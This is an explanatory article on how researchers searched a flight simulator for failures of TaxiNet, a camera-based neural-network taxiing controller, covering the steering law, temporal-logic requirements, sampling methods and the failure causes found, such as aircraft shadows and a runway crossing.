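# Falsification and Retraining of TaxiNet, a Camera-Based Aircraft Taxiing Controller

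## The taxiing system and the programme that tested it

TaxiNet is an experimental system that steers a taxiing aircraft along the centerline of a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from the image of a camera on the wing, and a conventional controller uses that estimate to steer. Boeing developed the system for Assured Autonomy, a research programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. It is a simple prototype that its developers did not intend for deployment.

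Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched a flight simulator for conditions under which TaxiNet strayed from the centerline, traced the causes and retrained the network. The share of simulated runs that met the tracking requirement rose from 55% to 86%. The team came from UC Berkeley, UC Santa Cruz and Boeing. Other groups have since applied their own analysis methods to the same taxiing task.

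Pilots keep an aircraft on the centerline mostly by looking out of the window. An aircraft without a pilot relies mainly on GPS, which has limited accuracy and can lose its signal because of bad weather or deliberate interference. Boeing's patent *Aircraft positioning on a taxiway* gives these weaknesses as the reason for also estimating position from cameras. The patent describes a system with several cameras, whereas TaxiNet uses one.

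### One steering cycle

The camera sits on the right wing and faces forward. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) studied a version in which each image has 360 by 200 pixels in three colours, or 216,000 numbers. From each image, the network computes the cross-track error (CTE), which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centerline in metres, and the heading error (HE), which is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and the centerline. It learned to do this from example images with known positions, without hand-written rules for finding the line.

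Engineers wrote the controller by hand. It turns the two estimates into what amounts to a steering angle. The aircraft then rolls forward along a slightly different path, the camera captures an image from the new position, and the cycle begins again. Engineers call this cycle the closed loop. The controller has no separate measurement of the aircraft's position, so an error in the estimates directly affects the steering.

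### The steering law, worked through

Fremont and colleagues do not print the formula of Boeing's controller. Asaadi and colleagues describe the one in their version as a proportional-integral-derivative controller, a standard design that responds to the present error, to its accumulated past and to its rate of change. Later research versions use something simpler, a purely proportional law:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

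Here p is the estimated CTE, θ the estimated HE and φ the steering angle. The law appears in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), which pairs it with a much smaller network that takes images of 8 by 16 pixels. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses that network as a test problem. The law therefore illustrates how such a controller works, but it should not be taken for the one in Boeing's prototype.

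The position p is in metres and the heading error θ is in degrees. The steering angle φ must also be in degrees, because if it were in radians, an aircraft 2 m off the line would steer by 1.48 radians, or about 85 degrees. The controller therefore steers by 0.74 degrees for each metre of offset and 0.44 degrees for each degree of heading error.

*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) and Boeing's patent both treat positions to the right of the centerline as positive and positions to the left as negative. If headings and steering angles to the right are also positive, the two minus signs in the control law make the aircraft steer back towards the line. The law also works with left as positive, provided that all three quantities use the same convention. A formula's signs need checking before it is used with another paper's conventions.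 For example, *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses a rudder command of 0.015d + 0.008θ, where d is the sideways position. Both terms have plus signs, so the command must use the opposite sign convention for direction.

Three cases show the law at work:

| True situation | Estimated p | Estimated θ | Steering angle φ | Effect |
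|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m right of the line, parallel to it | +3 m | 0° | −2.22° | Turns left, towards the line |
| 2 m right of the line, pointing 5° left | +2 m | −5° | −1.48° + 2.20° = +0.72° | Eases right, so as to level off |
| 3 m right of the line, parallel to it | −1 m (wrong) | 0° | +0.74° | Turns right, away from the line |

In the research versions, the aircraft moves at 5 m/s and has a wheelbase of 5 m. Its turning rate is the speed divided by the wheelbase, times the tangent of φ. Because this ratio is 1, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, write the turning rate as tan(−0.74p − 0.44θ). For small angles, one degree of steering turns the aircraft by about one degree per second. With correct estimates, the aircraft in the first row would halve its 3 m offset in about six seconds.

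In the third row, the dangerous case, the aircraft is 3 m to the right of the line but the network places it 1 m to the left. The controller therefore steers right, as it should for an aircraft 1 m to the left. The result depends on how the error develops. If the network keeps placing the aircraft 4 m too far left, the steering straightens out when the estimate reaches zero, and the aircraft then follows a path 4 m to the right of the line for as long as the error lasts. If the estimate instead stays at −1 m wherever the aircraft goes, while the heading estimate remains correct, the aircraft settles at a heading about 1.7 degrees to the right and drifts outwards by some 15 cm every second, or roughly 4 m in half a minute.

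Later papers use other networks for the same taxiing task, often under the same name. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses a TaxiNet with 24 layers, and *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses a classifier that sorts position into five bands and heading into three. A failure rate measured on one of these networks does not apply to another.

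### What Assured Autonomy was for

The aviation industry's long-established methods of approving software are poorly suited to neural networks, as *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains. Developers of flight software have to show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. To show that it does nothing else, they run tests derived from the requirements and then look for code that those tests never exercised. This method fails for a trained network because nothing in the network's source code corresponds to a requirement. The network could respond to an unforeseen input in a way that no reviewer could have predicted from the code.

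DARPA set up Assured Autonomy to find other ways to gain confidence in a system, both while engineers design it and while it operates. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), the first phase was 18 months of research on air, land and underwater vehicles. In each domain, an evaluation team supplied a vehicle and a set of problems, and technology teams tried their methods on them. Boeing, the evaluation team for aircraft, set the problems of tracking the centerline and avoiding obstacles on the runway, both of which matter for unmanned aircraft at airfields and on carrier decks. Its test platforms were a small aircraft, on which the teams later held a live exercise, and a simulation built around the flight simulator X-Plane.

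Three technology teams worked with Boeing. The Berkeley team developed VerifAI, a toolkit that generates test conditions, runs the simulations and records which ones end in a violation. It is meant for the design stage, when engineers can still change the network.

Collins Aerospace, in a team with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, worked mainly on guarding against network errors during operation. In its taxiing demonstration, separate monitors estimated the aircraft's position from GPS, inertial sensors and conventional image processing. A supervising component used these estimates to decide whether to let the aircraft proceed normally, slow it down or halt it. To provoke failures, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and then used to steer at four in the afternoon; Cofer reports that the monitor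 intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The demonstration provides evidence about the monitors but does not show how often a carefully trained network would need them.

Asaadi and colleagues at SGT, a company with researchers at NASA Research Park in California, built a statistical model that uses the camera images and the network's outputs to estimate the probability that the aircraft is actually within a set distance of the centerline at a given moment. The system could then continue, slow down or stop according to that probability.

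### The blind arrangement

Boeing gave the Berkeley team an initial version of TaxiNet without describing the images used to train it. A network tends to do badly in conditions missing from its training images, so a team that knew what was missing could have tested those conditions directly. The Berkeley researchers instead had to find the weak spots through the search.

The researchers learned the training parameters only after they had run all the experiments and drawn their conclusions. They then trained their own copy of TaxiNet at Berkeley and repeated everything, to rule out that small differences between the computers at Boeing and Berkeley had affected the results. They report that the outcome was qualitatively the same. All the published numbers and graphs come from this second round.

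The blind search is thus good evidence that the method can find failures without inside knowledge. The percentages, however, describe Berkeley's copy of the network, and the researchers collected them when they already knew how it had been trained and where it failed. This is no reason to distrust the percentages, but Fremont and colleagues published none from the first round to compare them with.

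### The 1.5 m requirement

Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was that it keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centerline at all times. The Berkeley team translated this into a logical formula that a computer can check against a simulated run. An aircraft 2 m off the centerline violates the requirement but may still be well inside the runway, so Fremont and colleagues counted runway departures separately.

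Other groups set different limits, so the same drive could pass under one and fail under another. Asaadi and colleagues used 2 m, in line with performance objectives that their industrial partner had obtained from professional pilots. Păsăreanu and colleagues set the limit at 8 m, the edge of their taxiway, and added a maximum heading error of 35 degrees. Chakraborty and Bansal counted a failure only at 10 m, where the aircraft leaves the runway.

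Comparing the network's estimates with known positions one image at a time, even over a large set of images, is not enough to show that the network meets the requirement. The requirement concerns the path of the aircraft, and errors of the same size can produce very different paths. Under the proportional law above, an error of 5 m that lasts a tenth of a second turns the aircraft by less than half a degree before the next good estimate corrects it, but a persistent error of only 1.6 m breaches the requirement because the aircraft settles 1.6 m from the centerline.

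A mean absolute error does not show whether the individual errors alternate between sides or all fall on one. The 24-layer network of Păsăreanu and colleagues had a mean absolute error of 1.185 m in CTE over 11,108 images. The steering largely evens out errors of this size if they alternate, but if they all fall on the same side along one stretch of runway, the aircraft follows a line more than a metre from the real one. Asaadi and colleagues likewise note that, in their own version, the aircraft can break the tracking limit even when the network estimates CTE accurately.

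The severity of an error also depends on where the aircraft is. Chakraborty and Bansal give the example of a fast drone, where the same misjudgement is far worse beside a wall than in an empty hallway. In a closed loop, each error also affects the next image. After a wrong turn, the aircraft sees the runway from a different position, possibly one unlike anything in the training images, and the next estimate may be worse. A fixed set of test images doesn't include sequences in which one error leads to another.

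Mathematical tools for analysing single images have the same limit. They can prove that small changes to an image's pixels will not change the network's output by more than a set amount. Julian and colleagues point out that this property concerns the network's inputs and outputs and does not establish what happens over many steps of steering.

The alternative is to run the complete system and watch where the aircraft goes. X-Plane makes this possible because it both renders the camera image and simulates the aircraft's motion. Falsification automates this testing by searching for conditions under which a system violates its requirement. Each such set of conditions is called a counterexample. For TaxiNet, a counterexample might be a starting position, a time of day and a type of cloud, all of which an aircraft could encounter on a real runway. A single counterexample shows that the system,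 as simulated, does not always meet the requirement. A search that finds none proves much less, because it may have missed rare failures.

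## How the search for failures worked

For its search, the Berkeley team combined VerifAI and X-Plane with Scenic, a programming language for describing a probability distribution over test scenes. Every test followed the same steps:

1. A program written in Scenic defines which starting conditions are possible and how likely each one is.
2. VerifAI picks one set of conditions and sends it to X-Plane.
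3. X-Plane sets up the scene, and TaxiNet steers the aircraft for 30 seconds.
4. A monitor compares the aircraft's path with the specification and computes a score, the robustness value ρ.
5. VerifAI stores the conditions and the score as one row of a table.

VerifAI treats the simulator as a black box that accepts a configuration and returns a trajectory, so it works with many different simulators (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, *VERIFAI*, 2019). But every test requires a full simulation, which Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues report can take a minute or more for some driving scenarios (*Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, 2021). They later cut the waiting time by running five copies of a driving simulator in parallel, which completed roughly three to five times as many tests in the same period.

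### The test program

Six parameters describe each taxiing test. The Scenic program gives them these ranges:

| Parameter | Range | How the program chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm, local time | Uniformly |
| Rain | None, or 25% to 100% | None with probability 2/3, otherwise uniformly |
| Clouds | Six types, from clear to stormy | Equally among all six if dry, otherwise only among types that fit with rain |
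| Sideways starting position | Up to 8 m left or right of the centerline | Uniformly |
| Starting position along the runway | 0 to 2,000 m | Uniformly |
| Starting heading | Up to 30° either side of the centerline | Uniformly |

The search draws rain and clouds from a joint distribution because choosing them independently would produce impossible weather, such as heavy rain from a clear sky. Each of the six cloud types appears without rain in one ninth of the runs, or about 440 times in 4,000. The distribution skips rain levels between zero and 25% because X-Plane seemed to draw rain only from about 25% upwards.

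Fremont and colleagues originally also varied the position and appearance of a tire mark on the runway, which they drew with a plugin they had written. They dropped the mark when experiments showed that it had a negligible effect on TaxiNet.

Scenic keeps such a program short. In a later variant of the test program, one line places the aircraft:

`ego = Plane at (-8, 8) @ rd`

The word `ego` marks the vehicle under test. The pair `(-8, 8)` means a value chosen uniformly from 8 m on one side of the centerline to 8 m on the other, and `rd` is the distance along the runway, which the program defines separately. A tester who wants more starts on one stretch of runway only has to change the definition of `rd`.

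Fremont and colleagues made the sideways and heading ranges wider than an aircraft would normally need so that the tests would be more varied. The aircraft still had to start on the runway and stay there for the whole run if it tracked the centerline properly, and it always had to be possible to reach the centerline within 10 seconds. These limits were meant to ensure that a failure reflected a fault in the system rather than an impossible task.

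### The link to the simulator

The team wrote an interface between VerifAI and X-Plane. A server inside VerifAI sends out each set of conditions. A client inside X-Plane receives it, sets up and runs the test, and sends back the data the monitor needs. The client relies on X-Plane Connect, an existing plugin that gives outside programs access to X-Plane's "datarefs", the named values that store the simulator's current state, including the aircraft's position and the weather.

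The interface lets a tester use Scenic to place a probability distribution on any of these values, including ones that the TaxiNet study never varied. It also converts a starting position described in a Scenic program, such as 3 m to one side and 500 m down the runway, into X-Plane's own coordinates. The interface is now part of the VerifAI toolkit, according to Scenic's *Supported Simulators* page.

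### The requirement as a formula

The Berkeley team wrote Boeing's 1.5 m requirement in Metric Temporal Logic, a notation for statements about how quantities behave over time:

φ_always = □(|CTE| ≤ 1.5)

The square means "at every moment from now on", which in these tests means until the simulation ends after 30 seconds. Fremont and colleagues print CTE without the vertical bars, but the requirement concerns distance from the line. If CTE is positive on the right and negative on the left, an aircraft 5 m to the left would satisfy the formula without the bars.

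This formula is of little use for the starting positions in the table. With a uniform choice of up to 8 m either side, only about 19% of starts lie within 1.5 m of the line. The other 81% would violate the formula before the aircraft had moved. For these tests the team therefore used a weaker requirement:

φ_eventually = ◇[0,10] □(|CTE| ≤ 1.5)

The diamond with its interval means "at some moment in the first 10 seconds". The formula therefore requires the aircraft to be within 1.5 m of the centerline by second 10 and to stay within that distance until the end. An aircraft that crosses the centerline at second 6 and continues more than 1.5 m past it violates the formula unless it returns to within 1.5 m by second 10 and stays there.

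### From pass or fail to a score

A formula is either true or false of a run, but a search works better with a number that measures how close the run came to a violation. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual choice, the robustness of the formula. A large positive value means the run never came close to a violation, a small positive value means it came close, and a negative value means the run broke the requirement and shows by how much. The search can then favor conditions similar to those of a near miss, which a true-or-false result would record only as a pass.

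A few rules determine robustness, and *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) gives them for a closely related logic. They start from the margin at a single moment t, which here is 1.5 − |CTE(t)|. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the period, because one bad moment breaks the requirement. "Eventually" takes the largest value over its interval, because one good moment satisfies it.

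For the "always" formula, the result is

ρ_always = min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 30 of (1.5 − |CTE(t)|) = 1.5 − (greatest distance from the line in the whole run)

The "eventually" formula combines both rules:

ρ_eventually = max over 0 ≤ s ≤ 10 of [ min over s ≤ t ≤ 30 of (1.5 − |CTE(t)|) ]

Here s is the moment from which the aircraft must stay near the line. A later s leaves a shorter stretch to check, and the smallest margin on a shorter stretch is never lower than on a longer one that contains it. The maximum therefore always occurs at s = 10, and the expression reduces to

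ρ_eventually = 1.5 − (greatest distance from the line between seconds 10 and 30)

So the monitor can ignore the first 10 seconds and look for the worst moment in the remaining 20. If the aircraft is never more than 0.9 m from the line in that time, ρ is 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6 and the run passes. If it strays to 4 m, ρ is 1.5 − 4 = −2.5 and the run fails. Some invented runs show how the two formulas differ:

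| Path of the aircraft | ρ_always | ρ_eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Starts 6 m off, then at worst 0.9 m off from second 10 | −4.5 | +0.6 |
| Starts on the line, strays to 4 m at second 20 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Starts 1 m off, swings out to 3 m at second 5, then at worst 1.2 m off from second 10 | −1.5 | +0.3 |
| Starts 8 m off, is still 1.7 m off at second 10, then closes in | −6.5 | −0.2 |

The last row shows roughly what the simple proportional law from the later research versions would produce at 5 m/s if the aircraft started parallel to the line and the network made no errors. The aircraft would need a little over 10 seconds to come within 1.5 m of the line. The deadline therefore suits Boeing's controller but may be too strict for another one, which is a reason not to apply the formula unchanged to other versions of the taxiing system.

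The preprint and the published version of the original study give ρ for the "always" formula opposite signs. The preprint defines it as the greatest deviation beyond 1.5 m, which would make a failing run positive and contradict the paper's own rule that violations have ρ ≤ 0. Fremont and colleagues corrected this in the published version by adding a minus sign. VerifAI's *Tutorial / Case Studies* page follows the published convention, in which positive values mean success.

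The score depends only on the worst moment, so an aircraft that swings out to 4 m from the line for half a second gets the same −2.5 as one that stays 4 m from it for 20 seconds. Corso and colleagues mention two other problems with using robustness to guide a search: its slope can change abruptly, and variables with large values can dominate it. The second problem does not arise here because both formulas contain only one variable.

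### Three ways to choose the next test

Random sampling draws each test independently from the distribution in the Scenic program. It is simple, and the share of failing runs directly estimates the failure rate under that distribution. However, it covers the possible conditions unevenly. A hundred random times of day, for example, will include clusters and gaps, and the tests may miss a problem that occurs only within a gap.

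Halton sampling avoids most of the gaps that random sampling leaves by taking its test points from a fixed sequence. In one dimension, the sequence divides the range into halves, then quarters, then eighths: 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8, 7/8. For a day that runs from 6 am to 6 pm, the first seven test times would be noon, 9 am, 3 pm, 7:30 am, 1:30 pm, 10:30 am and 4:30 pm. The times are spread fairly evenly over the day no matter how early the tester stops. A second parameter uses thirds instead of halves, beginning 1/3, 2/3, 1/9, so that the two parameters don't rise and fall together. If the second parameter is sideways position, the noon test would start 2.7 m to one side of the line and the 9 am test 2.7 m to the other.

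Unlike those two methods, cross-entropy sampling learns from the results. It divides the range of each parameter into equal intervals, or buckets, and gives each bucket a probability. After a failure, it raises the probability of the buckets that the failing conditions came from and lowers the probability of the others.

Suppose the 2,000 m of runway are divided into five 400 m buckets, each with a probability of 20%, and each failure scales every bucket's probability by 0.9 and then adds 10 percentage points to the bucket where it occurred. One failure between 800 and 1,200 m raises that bucket to 0.9 × 20% + 10% = 28% and lowers the other four to 18%. A second failure there raises it to about 35%. If failures really are more common on that stretch, sampling it more often produces more failures, which raise its probability further.

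Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos (2012), in *Falsification of temporal properties of hybrid systems using the cross-entropy method*, had applied this idea to testing embedded systems. They argued that choosing inputs uniformly is often a poor way to expose unusual failures. The cross-entropy method itself was older and was originally used to estimate very small probabilities.

Concentrating the search where failures have already appeared makes the counterexamples less varied. Dreossi and colleagues recommend samplers that ignore feedback when the goal is to collect varied examples, and samplers that use feedback when the goal is to produce similar counterexamples quickly. Viswanadha and colleagues found the same trade-off in seven simulated driving scenarios, running each method for 30 minutes per scenario. Cross-entropy sampling found more counterexamples than Halton sampling, but from a narrower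 set of conditions. They proposed a compromise that also rewards the sampler for trying neglected buckets, and it spread its tests more widely than cross-entropy while finding only slightly fewer counterexamples. These scenarios involved cars, and Fremont and colleagues did not report a similar comparison of samplers on the original TaxiNet.

Each parameter also has its own separate set of buckets. If a system failed only when it started on the left in the morning or on the right in the afternoon, failures would occur in both halves of the day and on both sides, so the sampler would leave all the probabilities about equal. Half of its tests would still go to harmless combinations.

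The share of failures among cross-entropy samples is not a failure rate, because the method is designed to shift sampling towards failures. A high share shows that the search worked. To estimate the failure rate under a given distribution, a tester needs samples that represent it.

### Letting an outside sampler set the parameters

Scenic let testers describe scenes conveniently, but before the TaxiNet study they could not search those scenes adaptively with cross-entropy sampling. This was because a Scenic program defined one fixed distribution, and cross-entropy sampling has to change the distribution after each result.

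The Berkeley team extended Scenic with external parameters, whose values come from a sampler outside the program. For each test, this sampler sets all the external parameters first, and the program then holds them fixed while it draws everything else as usual. In a traffic scene that Fremont and colleagues give as an example, Scenic picks the colours of two cars from a realistic distribution, while an optimisation method in VerifAI chooses the distance between them.

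In the current version of Scenic, a program needs only small changes to use VerifAI's samplers. `Range(-8, 8)` picks a value uniformly at random, while `VerifaiRange(-8, 8)` lets VerifAI pick it. Scenic's documentation gives Halton sampling as the default, and adding the line `param verifaiSamplerType = 'ce'` switches to cross-entropy. The tester must also pass each run's score back to the sampler, which needs the scores to learn.

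A sampled scene may break a rule in the program, for example by placing two objects in the same spot. Scenic discards such a scene without simulating it and draws another. The sampler still needs a score for the discarded scene, but there is no ρ to report, so Scenic by default returns a positive number, as if the run had passed. Cross-entropy sampling changes its probabilities only after failures, so the discarded scene doesn't affect the search.

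The search can start from unequal probabilities. An engineer who suspects trouble when the sun is low can give those hours more weight, and cross-entropy sampling will adjust the weights as results come in. If the suspicion is right, the search finds its first failures sooner. *Scenic* (2020) describes combining a prior distribution with an adaptive search in this way to reach conditions that tend to cause failures. The search produces a distribution over scenes, so engineers can draw new training images from it. The team later used the method on a retrained network to learn where it still failed.

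### Changing the scene instead of the pixels

Much research on neural network errors concerns adversarial examples. In the pixel-level version, a computer makes small changes to an image's pixels, often too small for a person to notice, until the network gives a wrong answer. These changes show that the network is fragile, but sunlight, rain and a camera are unlikely to produce exactly the same ones.

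VerifAI searches over scene properties that people can interpret, such as the time of day or the type of cloud, which its developers call a semantic feature space. Every point in this space is a scene that an aircraft could encounter, at least to the extent that the simulator is realistic. Changing one parameter also affects the whole run consistently. If the test moves from noon to 4 pm, X-Plane changes the light in every image throughout the 30-second run and places shadows to match the sun's position. A pixel-level attack on the closed loop would have to alter image after image as the aircraft moved.

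Six parameters define an entire test, whereas a single image contains 216,000 numbers in the version of TaxiNet that Asaadi and colleagues studied.

Dreossi and colleagues tested a simulated car that had to steer around a broken-down vehicle behind traffic cones. They used VerifAI to vary the colour of the broken-down vehicle, among other things. When that vehicle was orange, the network failed to detect the orange cones in front of it, so the car started changing lanes too late and crashed. An engineer can understand this failure, reproduce it and collect training images to address it.

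The choice of parameters limits what the search can find. The TaxiNet program does not include a dirty lens or other aircraft on the runway, so running it could not reveal failures caused by either. A pixel-level search could in principle cover any image, but a camera would never capture most of them.

### The first 4,000 runs

In the first experiment, Fremont and colleagues ran the original network through more than 4,000 tests drawn at random from the Scenic program, a total of over 33 hours of simulated taxiing. TaxiNet satisfied the "eventually" formula in 55% of the runs. In 9.1%, the aircraft left the runway entirely. Aircraft that tracked the line properly always stayed on the runway, so these departures make up about one in five of the runs that violated the formula.

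Because there were so many runs, the 95% margin of error is only about 1.5 percentage points for the satisfaction rate and 0.9 points for the departure rate. The choice of distribution affects the rates much more. A third of the runs have rain, and four in five start outside the 1.5 m band, many of them pointing well away from the runway's direction. In everyday taxiing, an aircraft might usually start close to the line, so the rates do not estimate how often the prototype would fail there. They do provide a baseline for later versions of the network, if those versions are tested on the same mixture of conditions.

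The original TaxiNet failed so often that random testing was enough to find failures. At a failure rate of 45%, a tester choosing conditions at random can expect the first counterexample after about two runs and the first runway departure after about eleven. The chance of ten consecutive passes is roughly 1 in 400. Corso and colleagues warn that random search becomes inefficient when counterexamples are rare. A system that failed once in 100,000 runs would take, on average, about five weeks of simulated taxiing to fail once, and a guided search could then save a great deal of time. Because the original TaxiNet failed far more often than that, the experiment provides little evidence about how well VerifAI finds rare failures.

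The team used the large number of runs to find out under which conditions the controller failed. The passing runs were as useful for this as the failing ones. A list of counterexamples might contain many early-morning runs simply because the program had tested many early mornings. Only a comparison with the successful runs at the same hour can show whether the hour makes a difference. VerifAI's table recorded the six conditions and the score ρ for every run, so the team could plot the score against each condition.

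## Light, weather and runway conditions that caused failures

Fremont and colleagues plotted the original network's scores against each test condition. In the plot for time of day, each dot is one run and a line shows the median score for each half-hour. VerifAI can group similar failures automatically, but with only six conditions the team could find the patterns by eye.

These plots are better evidence than records of ordinary taxiing would be, because the program chose the conditions at random. On real airfields, early departures might cluster in one season or on one runway, and an analyst would have to separate the effect of the hour from the effects of those other conditions. The test program chose the hour independently of the weather and the aircraft's position, so a large and steady difference between early and late morning must come from the hour. The plots still can't show whether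 brightness, colour or the angle of the sun matters, because all three change together.

Some points on the plots also rest on far fewer runs than others. The probabilities in the test program imply roughly these numbers for 4,000 runs:

| Group of runs | Expected number |
|---|---|
| One half-hour of the day, all weather | 167 |
| One half-hour of the day, clear sky only | 19 |
| Starts on one 150 m stretch of runway | 300 |

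### Time of day

TaxiNet consistently failed to track the centerline in the early morning. It worked well in the late morning, when almost all runs met the "eventually" requirement, and very well at noon.

Fremont and colleagues attribute the failures early in the day to dim light. This is plausible, because a painted line stands out less from the pavement in a dark image, but they did not test the effect of brightness separately. The sun is also low early in the day, which lengthens shadows and changes the colour of the scene, and any of these could have affected the estimates. A direct test would keep the sun in one place and change only the brightness. Evening results would provide a partial check, because if darkness alone were responsible, the network should also do badly at similar light levels late in the day. Fremont and colleagues do not discuss the evening separately.

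How dark it was at 6 am depends on the date and the place, and the 2020 study gives neither. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), a later study of the same taxiing task, places its simulated aircraft at Grant County International Airport (KMWH) in Washington State. The 2020 runs probably took place there too, because the test program adds eight hours to local time to get GMT, which is the winter offset of the US west coast. At that airport, 6 am with this offset is nearly two hours after sunrise in late June and nearly two hours before it in late December. "Early morning" is therefore a simulator clock setting, and an engineer would need to know the date to turn it into an operating limit.

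### Clouds

The team compared median scores over the day for three of the six cloud types: a clear sky, moderate "overcast" clouds and dark "stratus" clouds. TaxiNet did much worse under stratus than under a clear sky at 8 am, but better under stratus at 2 pm.

The network therefore did better in clear weather at some hours and in cloudy weather at others. A plot that pooled all hours would have averaged these opposite effects and might have shown little difference between clear and cloudy days.

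The morning result fits the dim-light explanation, since dark clouds make a dim scene dimmer, but part of the gap at 8 am could be due to rain. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) reprints the test program with slight updates. The program allows rain only with cloud types 3, 4 and 5, and half the runs with each of these types have rain. If the numbers run from clear to stormy, stratus is one of these types and clear sky is not. The stratus curve would then include rainy runs unless the team left them out, which they do not mention doing.

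At 2 pm the network did better in the weather that may have included rain, so rain cannot explain the reversal at that hour. The clear-sky curve also rose and fell irregularly over the day. Some of this could have been chance, because each half-hour had only about 19 runs, starting from widely scattered positions. The team investigated further.

### The shadow on clear afternoons

TaxiNet tracked poorly between 2 and 3 pm under a clear sky, which neither too little nor too much light explains. The runway is bright and easy to see in these images, and TaxiNet did very well at noon, when the light was brightest.

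The researchers then compared camera images from different hours. The aircraft's shadow enters the image shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon, but it is far less visible under clouds. The researchers suspected that the shadow was disturbing the network's estimates. This would explain why the network did well at noon, before the shadow appeared, and why at 2 pm it did better under dark clouds than in sunshine.

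To test the idea, the team wrote a new Scenic program with a clear sky and a fixed starting position, varying only the time of day. They chose the times by Halton sampling, which spreads them evenly. The shadow moves in the image with the time of day, so they could miss a short period of bad tracking if the test times had a gap.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, once as usual and once with shadow rendering switched off in X-Plane. TaxiNet's performance fluctuated strongly during the afternoon in the normal runs, but the fluctuations disappeared without shadows.

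This experiment is much stronger evidence than the plots because, at any given hour, the sun, the sky and the starting position were the same in both series, and only the shadows differed. Every run began from the same position, so the differences can't be due to some runs having harder starts by chance. The experiment supports Fremont and colleagues' conclusion that shadows are "a root cause" of the irregular afternoon performance.

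Fremont and colleagues describe disabling shadows in general, so the inference that the aircraft's own shadow caused the failures rests on the images. That inference is reasonable on an open runway, where little else casts a shadow into the camera's view. The experiment also doesn't show how the shadow affected the network. The network may have mistaken the shadow's edge for a painted line, or the shadow may have covered part of the real one. To find out, the team would have had to compare the network's estimates with the true position in each image as the shadow moved.

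The shadow explains the afternoon failures, but the early-morning failures have a different proposed cause, which the 2020 study did not test by experiment. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, a set of tutorial slides (Seshia, Torfah and colleagues, 2021), lists sensitivity to time among the failures found and gives the shadow as the confirmed root cause, though this is confirmed only for the afternoon.

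The accompanying paper by Torfah and colleagues supports the shadow finding using a different method. They ran 500 simulations of a TaxiNet system with a looser limit of 2.5 m, then used the results to train a program to warn when the network could not be trusted. The program received the weather, the time of day and the starting configuration, but no information about shadows. Its warning rule raised alerts mainly between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, and far fewer on very cloudy afternoons. The aircraft left the runway in most simulations of clear afternoons.

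The agreement is encouraging, though both studies used the same simulator and nearly the same test program. They differ on the early morning, when the original network consistently failed in 2020 but which does not stand out in the later account. The looser limit may be the reason, or the studies may have tested different networks.

A camera-based system can steer accurately on clear afternoons. Julian and colleagues tested a different, much smaller network in 400 runs, with 100 for each of four cloud conditions and random times between 9 am and 3 pm. After 20 seconds, every aircraft was within about 1 m of the centerline and within 2 degrees of the right heading. Their tests were easier, because the aircraft started at most 5 m from the line and 20 degrees off course, and the hours left out the early morning, though they included 2 to 3 pm. The afternoon failures thus came from the network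 that Boeing supplied, and retraining later evened out its performance over the day.

### Where another runway crosses

TaxiNet behaved similarly along the 2,000 m of runway, except when the aircraft started between about 1,350 and 1,500 m. In that stretch, the median score fell to about −30 and reached a low of −32.

A score of −30 means that the aircraft strayed 31.5 m from the centerline, and −32 means 33.5 m. These scores are medians, so half of the runs went at least that far. An aircraft that started on the centerline and ended 31.5 m away after 30 seconds would have moved sideways at about a metre per second. The aircraft drove off the runway and kept going, which a small tracking error would not cause.

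The airport map showed another runway crossing the test runway at about 1,450 m. In the simulator's images, the test runway's centerline and edge markings are obscured at the crossing.

The plot shows where the aircraft started, not necessarily where it went wrong. Fremont and colleagues do not give its speed, but at the 5 m/s used in later research versions, a run covers 150 m. An aircraft that started at 1,350 m would reach the crossing after about 20 seconds, while one that started at 1,200 m would not reach it. This fits the position of the bad stretch.

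The stretch near the crossing makes up 7.5% of the possible starting positions. If the median was near −30 throughout, at least half of the runs that began there left the runway. Those runs would be nearly 4% of all runs and at least two fifths of the 9.1% that left the runway. The stretch accounts for a much smaller share of the violations of the 1.5 m requirement, which occurred in 45% of runs. Even if every run that began there violated it, five out of six violations were in runs that started elsewhere.

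Fremont and colleagues regard the failure as easy to explain, and the hidden markings are a natural explanation. However, their evidence is limited to the location and the images, and they did not repeat the runs with the markings restored. The crossing also adds a broad strip of pavement at an angle, possibly with its own markings, and an aircraft that followed those would also end up far from its line. Painting the centerline across the intersection in the simulator would help to distinguish the two explanations. The remedy depends on which is correct. If the network loses the line, the aircraft could perhaps hold its last good heading for a few seconds, but if the network follows the wrong line, the system would first have to detect the error. Retraining reduced this failure but did not eliminate it.

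### Tire marks

The tire mark that Fremont and colleagues dropped from the test program had a negligible effect on TaxiNet, but they do not report the size of the effect or how many runs they used to measure it.

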